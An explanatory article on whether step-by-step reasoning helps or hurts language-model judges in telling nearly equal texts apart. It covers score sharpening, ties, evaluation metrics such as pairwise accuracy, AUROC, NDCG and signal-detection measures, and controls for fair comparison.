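# Whether step-by-step reasoning helps or hurts language models in judging fine differences

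## What it means to judge with and without step-by-step reasoning

A large language model is a program that predicts text. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as one that estimates a probability distribution over text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To produce an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, so everything the model has already written affects what it writes next.

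A judge model is a language model that scores, compares or classifies text or code. It might pick the better of two chatbot answers, rate how relevant a passage is to a search query, or report whether two programs behave alike. *FairJudge* (2026) lists two main uses, evaluating other models and preference-based alignment. In preference-based alignment, developers train a model on verdicts about which response is better. Both uses often involve items of nearly equal quality, such as answers from two successive versions of the same model.

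Asking a judge model for some reasoning before its verdict has been common since 2023. Published results conflict on whether this makes the judge better or worse at telling nearly equal items apart.

### Three ways to obtain a verdict

Suppose a news article reports that engineers inspected a road bridge on 9 March and the city closed it on 12 March. Summary A gives 12 March as the date of the closure. Summary B is identical except that it gives 9 March. A judge model receives the article and both summaries and has to pick the better summary.

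In a direct judgement, the prompt asks for only the verdict, and the first token the model writes is "A" or "B". Any comparison of the dates happens inside the network while it processes the prompt, and leaves no written record. The model might give A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, but if the software always picks the more likely token, the user sees only "A".

A chain of thought is text in which a model reasons step by step before it gives its answer. In the bridge example, before giving its verdict, the model might write that the article dates the closure to 12 March, that summary A gives the same date, that summary B gives the date of the inspection instead, and that A is therefore more accurate. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such text by including a few worked examples in the prompt, each with the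 reasoning written out between question and answer. Kojima and colleagues used no examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" and then used a second prompt to extract the answer from the reasoning.

A trace is the reasoning that a model writes for one item. If the model judged the same summaries again, it could write a different trace, perhaps one in which it praises the clarity of both, never mentions the date and declares a tie. A model that judges directly draws its verdict $v$ from $p(v \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. If it first writes a trace $z$, it draws the verdict from $p(v \mid x, z)$, so the verdict depends on which trace it happened to write. An explanation that the model writes after its verdict cannot change that verdict.

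The third set-up is a thinking mode, a setting of a model that its developers have trained to reason at length before answering. The prompt doesn't have to ask for reasoning, and the reasoning appears in a separate block before the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for the Claude models, describes the model restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. On the bridge example, the model might go through every fact in the article, flag the date, return to the article to confirm that 9 March was the inspection, and then choose A.

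Some models let the user switch reasoning off without changing the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Qwen3 family is a common example. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the largest models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. To turn reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, and the model goes straight to the answer. Users can also limit the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer from what it has so far.

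A switch like this lets experimenters give the same weights the same prompt and vary only the reasoning. However, Qwen's developers drew the reasoning examples used in training from problems in areas such as mathematics, code and logic, while the non-reasoning examples also covered creative writing, translation and role-play. A gap between the modes could therefore come partly from this difference in training, not just from the reasoning trace.

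The experiment is no longer possible with several of the strongest commercial models. Users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, though they can in Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but its two highest effort settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning efforts from "low" to "max", with no "none", but OpenAI still offers "none" on the faster GPT-6.1 Terra. Even with thinking on, Claude may produce no trace, because what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking lets the model skip reasoning on requests that look simple. Outside researchers also cannot read the raw reasoning, since the service returns at most a summary.

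### Differences of degree and differences of fact

A fine-grained distinction can be a small difference in degree, such as when one essay argues its case slightly better than another, or when a passage is partly relevant to a query. No single feature determines the right answer, and careful human readers may disagree about it.

A fine difference can also be a small change with a definite consequence. For example, one program may have "<" where another has "<=", a name may have one wrong letter, or a summary may give the wrong day for a bridge closure. Two texts or programs that are identical except for one such change form a minimal pair. Even if the change is a single character among thousands, the correct verdict is clear, because the program either processes the last item in the list or it doesn't.

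There is reason to expect step-by-step reasoning to affect these differently. Checking the date takes three easy steps, which are finding it in the article, finding it in the summary, and comparing the two. Once both dates are in the trace, the verdict mostly follows from them. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that chain of thought lets a model split a problem into intermediate steps and so spend more computation on problems that need more steps. But a trace that omits the date or copies it wrongly is a poor basis for the verdict.

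There is no set sequence of steps for judging which of two good essays is slightly better. A trace can list considerations, but no rule fixes their weights, and a model may well describe both essays as "clear and well organized" because the difference between them can be too small to put into words. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that chain of thought helps mainly in mathematics and logic. It defines a problem as symbolic if it has a natural and widely agreed formal system behind it, and treats the difference between symbolic and non-symbolic problems as a spectrum. Comparing two programs is near the symbolic end, and ranking two essays is near the non-symbolic end.

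A judge can face both questions of fact and questions of degree about the same pair of texts. For example, checking whether summary B is accurate is a question of fact. If the judge finds one wrong date in an otherwise faithful summary, it still has to decide how many points to deduct on a ten-point scale, which is a question of degree.

### Scoring one item, comparing two, and reading the answer

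In pointwise judging, the model scores each item alone, and the user compares the scores afterwards. In pairwise judging, both items appear in one prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pointwise scoring takes far less computation but may miss subtle differences between two particular items. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 10 candidates make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

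The format also affects what a reasoning trace can contain. A pointwise judge that reasons about summary B never sees summary A, so the date comes up only if the judge happens to check it against the article. A pairwise judge sees both nearly identical summaries and can more easily find the one place where they differ.

Pairwise judging introduces position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a certain position. To address this, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and declared a winner only if the two verdicts agreed, and a tie otherwise. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also ran both orders but averaged the outputs. The choice of method matters for small differences, because the first rule can turn a weak preference into a tie where averaging could keep it. Wang and colleagues also distinguish pairwise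 scoring, where the judge scores each text in a shared prompt, from pairwise ranking, where it only picks the better text.

The simplest way to read a judge's answer is to take the written score, the number or letter that appears in the output. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *G-Eval* that models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties between texts that differ slightly.

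Their alternative was to use the token probabilities. Just before a judge writes its score, it has a probability for each score it could give, and these probabilities make up the score distribution. Its mode is the single most probable score. Its mean weights every score by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Suppose that a pointwise judge arrives at these invented figures for the bridge summaries, on a scale from 1 to 10:

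| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Summary B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.75 |

Both summaries have a written score of 8, but the means put A ahead by a quarter of a point. The judge's output therefore contains a difference between the summaries that the written scores don't show.

Services do not always return token probabilities. Liu and colleagues could not get them from GPT-4, so they sampled its score 20 times and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability. The two methods can measure different things when a judge reasons first, because token probabilities read after a reasoning trace reflect only that trace, while repeated sampling with a fresh trace each time also captures the variation between traces.

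A user can also ask the judge to state its confidence, for instance that it is 80% sure A is better. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. It doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the model generates the figure as text, and "80%" may not match either the token probabilities or how often verdicts with that stated confidence are correct.

### How reasoning first became the default

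Chain-of-thought prompting began with problems such as arithmetic word puzzles. In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that the written steps suggest how a model might have reached its answer, though they noted that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question. They also thought the method could apply, at least in principle, to any task that people can solve through language. Judging a text is such a task. After Kojima and colleagues reduced the method to one added sentence, trying it on a new task took very little effort.

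Judge models followed within a year. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), an early study, used ChatGPT as a general-purpose grader of generated text, including summaries and stories. *G-Eval*, from the same month, brought the term "chain of thought" into judging, but used it in an unusual sense. The model received the task description and the criteria and wrote a list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article, identifying its main points and checking the summary against them. Liu and colleagues put this list into the prompt for every summary, with a form at the end for "scores ONLY", so the model never reasoned in writing about the particular summary it was scoring. *G-Eval* is better understood as direct judgement with more detailed instructions, and evidence about its "chain of thought" is only loosely relevant to whether a judge should write a reasoning trace.

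The prompts that Zheng and colleagues published three months later are closer to what most people now mean by judging with step-by-step reasoning. Their default prompts, for comparing two answers and for grading one, tell the judge to explain briefly before giving its verdict. One attraction was that people could read the reasons for a score. They kept the label "chain of thought" for a separate prompt, for mathematics and reasoning questions, in which the judge first solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own. But their default prompts also ask for a brief chain of thought in the ordinary sense of the term.

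"Reasoning first" covers a wide range of practices. *JudgeBench* (2024) includes one judge that indicates which response it prefers without having to explain why, and another that writes its own reference answer and analyses both responses before giving a verdict. Thinking modes widen the range further and make whether a judge reasons by default depend on the model rather than the prompt.

The case for reasoning before answering rested largely on tasks with a checkable answer. Sprague and colleagues dispute the common belief that chain of thought beats direct answering on nearly all reasoning problems, symbolic or not. A more specific worry for judges is that reasoning first can narrow the score distribution, as Wang and colleagues found. The same reasoning that helps a judge catch a wrong date could also erase its quarter-point preference between two nearly equal texts. Later work has had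 to examine which effect is larger, and for which kinds of difference.

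## How sensitivity to small differences is measured

A judge is sensitive if its output reliably changes in the right direction when the items differ slightly. Researchers measure this in several ways, and a judge that does better on one measure can do worse on another, even with only four items.

In this invented example, human assessors grade four passages for relevance to a search query, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst. The top two count as relevant. A judge model scores each passage between 0 and 1, once directly and once after writing a reasoning trace.

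| Passage | True relevance | Counts as relevant | Direct judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| P2 | 2 | yes | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| P3 | 1 | no | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| P4 | 0 | no | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The direct judge's scores fall gradually from P1 to P4. The reasoning judge's scores are polarised, with nothing between 0.01 and 0.99.

### A better classifier can be a worse ranker

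Accuracy at a threshold is the share of items whose scores fall on the correct side of a cut-off $t$:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t] = y_i\,\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of item $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the item is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At a threshold of 0.5, the direct judge gets 3 of 4 passages right, because P2 is relevant but scores only 0.45. The reasoning judge gets all 4 right.

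Pairwise accuracy compares every two items that differ in true quality. If the judge orders $C$ pairs correctly and $D$ wrongly, and gives equal scores in $T$ pairs, then with half credit for ties:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{C + D + T}$$

Four passages make six pairs. The direct judge orders all six correctly. The reasoning judge orders four correctly and ties P1 with P2 and P3 with P4. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so it scores $(4 + 1)/6$, or 5/6. The reasoning judge therefore ranks the passages less accurately than the direct judge, even though it classifies them more accurately.

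The reasoning judge's failure is more serious than the direct judge's. Moving the threshold to 0.4 gives the direct judge 4 out of 4, but no threshold can separate P1 from P2 in the reasoning judge's scores. Rescaling doesn't help either, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores keeps the same top-ranked item and preserves every tie, as Landesberg (2026) proves in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

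When a tie earns half credit, a judge that ties every pair scores 50%, the same as the average for a judge that guesses at random. To tell them apart, a study also has to report the tie rate, $T/(C+D+T)$. In this example, the rate is 0 for the direct judge and 2/6 for the reasoning judge.

A tie rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many items really are equally good. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) tests automatic translation metrics on data in which expert reviewers gave the same score to 53% of the English–German pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Its version of pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit for a tie that the experts also gave, and none for any other tie. The paper also reports that older measures can reward coarse scores. Kendall's $\tau$, a common rank correlation, is usually undefined when a metric gives every translation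 of a sentence the same score, and the evaluation then left that sentence out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets, which removed many of the hardest sentences and raised the metric's correlation by a wide margin. Polarised scores could raise a correlation in the same way.

### Measures that need only yes-or-no labels

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item outscores a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

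$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so it doesn't penalise the direct judge for scoring P2 at 0.45. But both judges in the example get a perfect 1.0. AUROC compares relevant passages only with irrelevant ones, so losing the order of P1 and P2 doesn't lower the reasoning judge's AUROC.

It also averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that nobody would use. Someone screening thousands of programs for security flaws may be able to tolerate false alarms on only 1% of the sound ones. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate $\alpha$ measures performance under such a limit:

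$$\text{recall at } \alpha = \max_{t\,:\,\text{FPR}(t) \le \alpha} \text{TPR}(t)$$

TPR, or recall, is the share of true cases at or above the threshold, and FPR is the share of negative cases at or above it. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.99 to 95% of the true cases and 2% of the negatives, and 0.01 to everything else. Its AUROC is high, at 0.965. But to keep the FPR below 1%, the user must set the threshold above 0.99, which reduces recall to zero. Software that admits tied cases at random until it reaches the limit would report a recall of about 0.475 here.

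This measure gives unstable results on small test sets because it depends on very few items. With 200 negatives and a 1% limit, the scores of the top three negatives determine the threshold.

### Measures for graded labels

Search researchers often report NDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the first ten results. It adds up the relevance grades of those results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the total for the ideal order:

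$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} r^{*}_i / \log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the grade of the result at position $i$, and $r^{*}_i$ is the grade at that position in the ideal order. Some versions use $2^{r}-1$ in place of $r$. The measure ignores everything below position ten and gives little weight to the last few positions in the top ten. Swapping two results whose grades differ by one changes the score about 30 times as much at positions 1 and 2 as at positions 9 and 10.

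The direct judge has an NDCG of 1. The reasoning judge's NDCG depends on how the software orders the tied passages. It is 1 if both ties are broken in the right order and 0.908 if both are broken in the wrong order, with an average of 0.954 over all possible orders. If the software keeps tied passages in their original order and the file lists the best ones first, the reasoning judge's NDCG is 1, the same as the direct judge's.

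Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, found a case where the handling of ties reversed a comparison. They ran ranking models in a 16-bit number format, which rounded many slightly different scores to the same value. One small model, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, appeared to beat a competitor by 75.04 to 74.48 on NDCG@10. Averaged over all orders of the tied passages, it lost by 68.38 to 74.22. The datasets tended to list relevant passages early, which probably explains the inflated result. Rounding caused these ties, but ties from polarised scores would have the same effect. The handling of ties can also vary within a single paper. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) breaks ties by document identifier on some datasets and gives each tied document the group's average gain on another.

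Mean squared error measures how far the scores lie from graded human labels $h_i$ on the same scale:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - h_i)^2$$

With the relevance grades divided by 3 to put them between 0 and 1, the direct judge has a squared error of 0.055 and the reasoning judge 0.052. The direct judge ranks the passages correctly but scores the most relevant ones too low. Doubling its scores and subtracting 0.2 gives 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, and cuts the error to 0.001. No conversion of the reasoning judge's scores can bring its error below 0.028, because each pair of tied passages has to share one value. Squared error therefore doesn't separate errors that rescaling can easily correct from information lost in ties.

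Squared error has an advantage where people disagree. Wang and colleagues point out that a judge minimises its expected squared error by reporting exactly how likely people are to prefer each response, but maximises its expected accuracy by naming the response they are more likely to prefer, however small the margin. Their accuracy figures for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared, include only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which all the raters agreed. The excluded comparisons, more than a third of the total, probably include many of the closest calls. For squared error, they kept every comparison and averaged the raters' votes.

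### Separating sensitivity from a preference for one answer

Signal-detection theory comes from the study of human perception. It separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily the observer says "yes". Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of true cases that get a "yes", and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of negative cases that get one. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

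where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The index $d'$ measures sensitivity. The criterion $c$ measures bias, and is positive for a judge that is reluctant to say "yes". Three invented judges, tested on equal numbers of true and negative cases, have the same $d'$:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious judge | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.715 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
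| Neutral judge | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.770 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Permissive judge | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.715 | 1.48 | −0.74 |

If writing a trace only made the cautious judge more willing to say "yes", its accuracy could rise by more than five points with no gain in sensitivity. Real models also differ in how readily they say "yes". In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models recognise when a request calls for a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, with equal weight given to requests that needed a tool and requests that didn't. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most requests, including many that didn't need it.

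The formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of case, and it gives no finite value if a judge's hit rate is exactly 1 or its false-alarm rate is 0. A change to the set-up can also affect both sensitivity and the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, moves only the criterion. Across 168,000 trials with three models, a higher temperature both moved the criterion and raised AUROC.

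A prompt that reduces one kind of error can also increase another. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers that met the same number of requirements, and pairs in which one answer met more. With a neutral prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stated a preference in 25.8% of the comparisons where the answers were equally good. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but the model also went from catching 94% of one-requirement differences to catching 50%, because it now called many of them ties. If the study had counted only unjustified preferences, the stricter prompt would have looked like a clear improvement.

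Minimal pairs deal with bias more directly. The two members of a pair have opposite correct answers, as a vulnerable program and its patched version do, and the judge scores a point only if it gets both right:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j]\;\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}'_j = y'_j]$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ and $\hat{y}'_j$ are the judge's answers for the two members of pair $j$. A judge that labels every program vulnerable has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of zero. Independent 50/50 guesses give a pair accuracy of 25%.

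Pair accuracy can be too harsh, though. If a judge scores the vulnerable program at 0.8 and the patched one at 0.7, it ranks them correctly but gets no credit, because a threshold of 0.5 labels both vulnerable. Dong and colleagues used the scores to distinguish models that miss a difference from those that detect it but give the same answer anyway. In some of their pairs, a person uses a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A model that ignores the humidity favours "yes" equally in both cases. A model that responds to the humidity but is too permissive may also answer "yes" to both, but it favours "yes" more strongly for the dry room.

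The same experiment shows that models can be insensitive to degree even when they don't reason step by step. Dong and colleagues graded each action by how much closer it brought the situation to its goal. With reasoning off, most models answered "yes" more often to actions that didn't make things worse than to actions that did. But none answered "yes" reliably more often to an action that helped by three steps than to one that helped by a single step.

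### Scales produce ties too

The reasoning judge produced ties in the four-passage example, but a rating scale can also produce them without written reasoning. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score chatbot responses from 0 to 100 with a single whole number and no explanation. The model used only about 20 different scores, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 matched pairs of responses. When it was given both responses in one prompt and could choose A, B or a tie, it chose a tie for only 3.9% of pairs. Accuracy against the dataset's reference scores, with half credit for ties, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

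The fall in ties proves little in itself, because the pairwise prompt told GPT-5 to declare one only if the responses were truly indistinguishable. A model could obey by guessing. But a guesser would be right half the time, and on the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied and the reference did not, the pairwise verdicts were right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these responses apart, and the difference was lost when it had to put a number on each one separately. (The full set was also easier than it sounds, since 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately unhelpful one.)

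GPT-5 can do hidden reasoning before it answers, so reasoning may have affected its scores in the study. But GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which have no thinking mode, gave both responses the same score in 57.8% and 60.7% of pairs in a smaller test with 500 prompts, so coarse scores evidently don't require reasoning. A judge that chose evenly at random among 20 scores would tie only about 5% of pairs, so the number of available scores isn't the main problem either. A rate near 60% means that the judges kept giving responses to the same prompt the same few scores.

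Fewer ties do not guarantee better choices. In another test, Landesberg had the judge pick the best of four responses and measured how much of the possible gain over random choice it achieved. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the gain by comparing all six pairs and 26.2% by scoring each response separately. GPT-5 also did better with separate scores, though on only 40 prompts. In a small test consistent with the tie results, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the score lowered the share of correct choices from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts, but this difference of about 12 prompts is too small to be conclusive.

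A longer scale helps only if the scoring method makes use of the extra options. Wang and colleagues compared scales with 9 and 99 options in direct judgement. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs with 9 options and on 20% with 99. When they used the mean score, rounded to a whole number, ties fell from 16% with 9 options to 3% with 99. On the pairs whose most probable scores tied with 9 options, comparing the unrounded means was 72% accurate, so those ties had hidden real differences.

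In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers on the scale while keeping the judge, responses and criteria the same. They tried thirteen scales, mainly with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, the average score was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale and 89.9 on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48.

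Many of the largest shifts occur because the judge favours certain numbers. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because 7 is a round number. That 7.0 converts to 80 out of 100, whereas a 5 out of 5 converts to 100. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent response reduced the share of large shifts on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale from 64.8% to 3.2% for a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for Arena-Hard.

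Scores can shift without any loss of sensitivity, because the ranking stays the same if every score drops by ten points. Kim and colleagues measured both score shifts and ranking ability for several judges, using questions with known answers. Gemma-3-4B ranked better than Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.841, yet 88.0% of its scores moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed, against 15.7% for Qwen3-8B. But the pile-up of scores at the top of the 0 to 5 scale does affect ranking. If 78.9% of responses share one score, at least 62% of randomly chosen pairs tie.

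### Why consistency is not sensitivity

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can seem precise. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured consistency by putting the same item to a judge under two differently worded instructions that ask for the same decision. Their Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which the two decisions match:

$$\text{JSS} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,\,p') \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,j(p) = j(p')\,\big]$$

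Here $j(p)$ is the judge's decision on prompt $p$, and $P$ is the set of paired prompts. Despite the name, a high score means that the judge is insensitive to wording. The formula does not use the correct answer, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings of every item gets the maximum score of 1.0.

The benchmark's first version, since withdrawn, always put the correct candidate first in pairwise comparisons, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have scored the same as a perfect judge. The new version presents each pair in both orders, so that judge would be right only 50% of the time, though its answers would still be perfectly consistent.

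Real judges can also be far more consistent than accurate. On a task of rating summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, the Claude Sonnet model in the study repeated its rating 99% of the time when given the identical prompt again. It matched the expert rating on only 45.2% of the summaries, the best result among 25 judges. A judge that gave every summary a 4 would be perfectly consistent and match the experts on 34.8%. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on coherence by 18.1 percentage points on average, beyond the judges' ordinary variation on identical prompts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the reduction was only 7.4 points. Coarser output made the judges look more stable, and polarised scores could do the same for a reasoning judge.

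Reliability statistics from human testing have a similar weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated one for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had checked short science answers against lists of required points. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, and showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors came from leniency.

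### Controls for a fair comparison

To show that reasoning caused a difference in sensitivity, an experiment has to hold the rest of the set-up constant. Usami and colleagues define a judge as a combination of model weights, chat template, scoring instructions, sampling settings, answer-reading software and serving system, and treat a judge as new if any of these changes. The main controls for comparing direct and reasoning judges are as follows.

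- Both judges should use the same weights and run on the same system. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.
- Both should use the same scale, with the same endpoints and number of options. Otherwise favourite numbers and ties could create a difference that has nothing to do with reasoning.
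- The experimenter should read both judges' scores in the same way. Comparing a direct judge's mean score with a reasoning judge's written score would favour the direct judge, because means rarely tie. Reporting the mode and the mean for both judges shows how much depends on this choice.
- The test should contain close comparisons and report them separately. In Landesberg's data, adding clearly unhelpful responses raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge had not become any better at separating similar responses.
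- The reasoning judge should write several traces for each item, since a single trace may be unusually good or bad. If the experimenter averages the resulting scores, the direct judge needs the same number of samples. Averaging by itself breaks ties: in one of Landesberg's tests, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%.
- The results should include a count of answers that the software could not read, with refusals listed separately. Zhu lost 30 of 210 responses this way, including every response to two of the questions, so the remaining items were no longer a fair sample. Usami and colleagues set aside any judge with more than 1% invalid output, and did so for one that had picked the better answer 98% of the time. Token limits matter as well, because a limit that is ample for a one-word verdict can cut off a trace before it reaches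 an answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 tokens, which removes one source of unfairness but may still be too short for a model that reasons at length.

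## How committing to one line of reasoning narrows the scores

After a judge model writes a reasoning trace, its score distribution is usually narrower than in a direct judgement, an effect that researchers call sharpening. The judge could have written many other traces about the same item, some of which would have led to a different score. Sharpening does no harm if the item has one correct score and most traces reach it. But when two items are nearly equal, the difference between them may lie in how often the judge would reach each score, which a single trace can't show.

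### Averaging over all the traces a judge could write

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ a trace and $s$ a score. Taking every possible trace into account, the probability of a score is

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, z)$$

Each trace leads to its own score distribution, and the sum weights that distribution by how likely the model is to write the trace. There are too many possible traces to compute the sum exactly, but repeated sampling gives an estimate. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for answers in general, and notes that an answer can be very probable because many traces lead to it, even if no single trace is likely.

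In this invented example, a judge scores two responses, each with one flaw. It gives a response a 7 if its reasoning trace describes the flaw as minor and a 4 if the trace describes it as serious.

| | Probability of "minor flaw" (score 7) | Probability of "serious flaw" (score 4) | Mean over traces | Score after the most likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Response B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 7 |

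Averaged over traces, B leads by 0.9 points. But the most likely trace gives both responses a 7, so a judge that writes only that trace ties them. If the judge samples one trace at random for each response, it ranks B higher 36% of the time, ranks A higher 6% of the time and ties them the other 58%. (Averaging the scores from many traces would recover the difference, while a majority vote would still give both a 7.)

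The law of total variance shows how much of the spread a single trace leaves out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x, z)\big]}_{\text{within traces}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{z}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, z]\big)}_{\text{between traces}}$$

The within-trace variance is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written its reasoning. The between-trace variance comes from differences in the average score from trace to trace. In the example, each trace fixes the score, so all the variance (2.16 for A and 0.81 for B) is between traces. If each trace instead left a 5% chance of a score one point higher and a 5% chance of a score one point lower, this would add a within-trace variance of only 0.1. Someone who read the token probabilities after a "minor flaw" trace would see that 0.1 but miss the variance between traces.

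The mean score can't break this tie, because it is 7.0 for both responses after a "minor flaw" trace. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that the mean can separate distributions that share a mode. This works only if the distributions still differ when the user reads them, and here a single trace has made them identical.

A direct judgement can have a different score distribution from the average over reasoning traces, because the model computes the two differently. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction explicitly. In the bridge example, nearly every trace might notice the wrong date and give summary B a low score, while a direct judgement misses the date and spreads its probability around 8. The distribution over traces would then be both narrower and better. A narrower spread after reasoning can therefore mean either that the judge has ignored other plausible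 readings or that it has settled a question the direct judgement left open. Telling these apart requires several traces per item and, ideally, a correct answer to compare them with.

### How a trace settles the score before the judge gives it

Sharpening can happen gradually. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines a distribution for each point in a trace, by asking how likely each answer would be if the model stopped reasoning there:

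$$p_k(a) = p(Y = a \mid Q, C_{1:k})$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $C_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ steps of the trace and $a$ is a possible answer. For response A, the probability of a score of 7 might start at 0.6 and fall to 0.5 after the judge writes that the response omits an exception. It might then rise to 0.8 after the judge adds that few readers will need the exception, and reach 0.99 once the judge writes "this is a minor flaw". A different second sentence could have led the same judge towards a 4.

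Stating the final answer after step-by-step reasoning is close to copying. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) gives an arithmetic example in which a model assigned the digit 7 a probability of 16% when it first calculated it and 99.99% when it repeated it as the final answer. In another case, the model wrote an incorrect 3 at a probability of 4.9%, which rose to 97.7% when it repeated the digit as its answer. The high final probability mostly measures whether the answer matches the earlier text, so it is weak evidence that the calculation was right.

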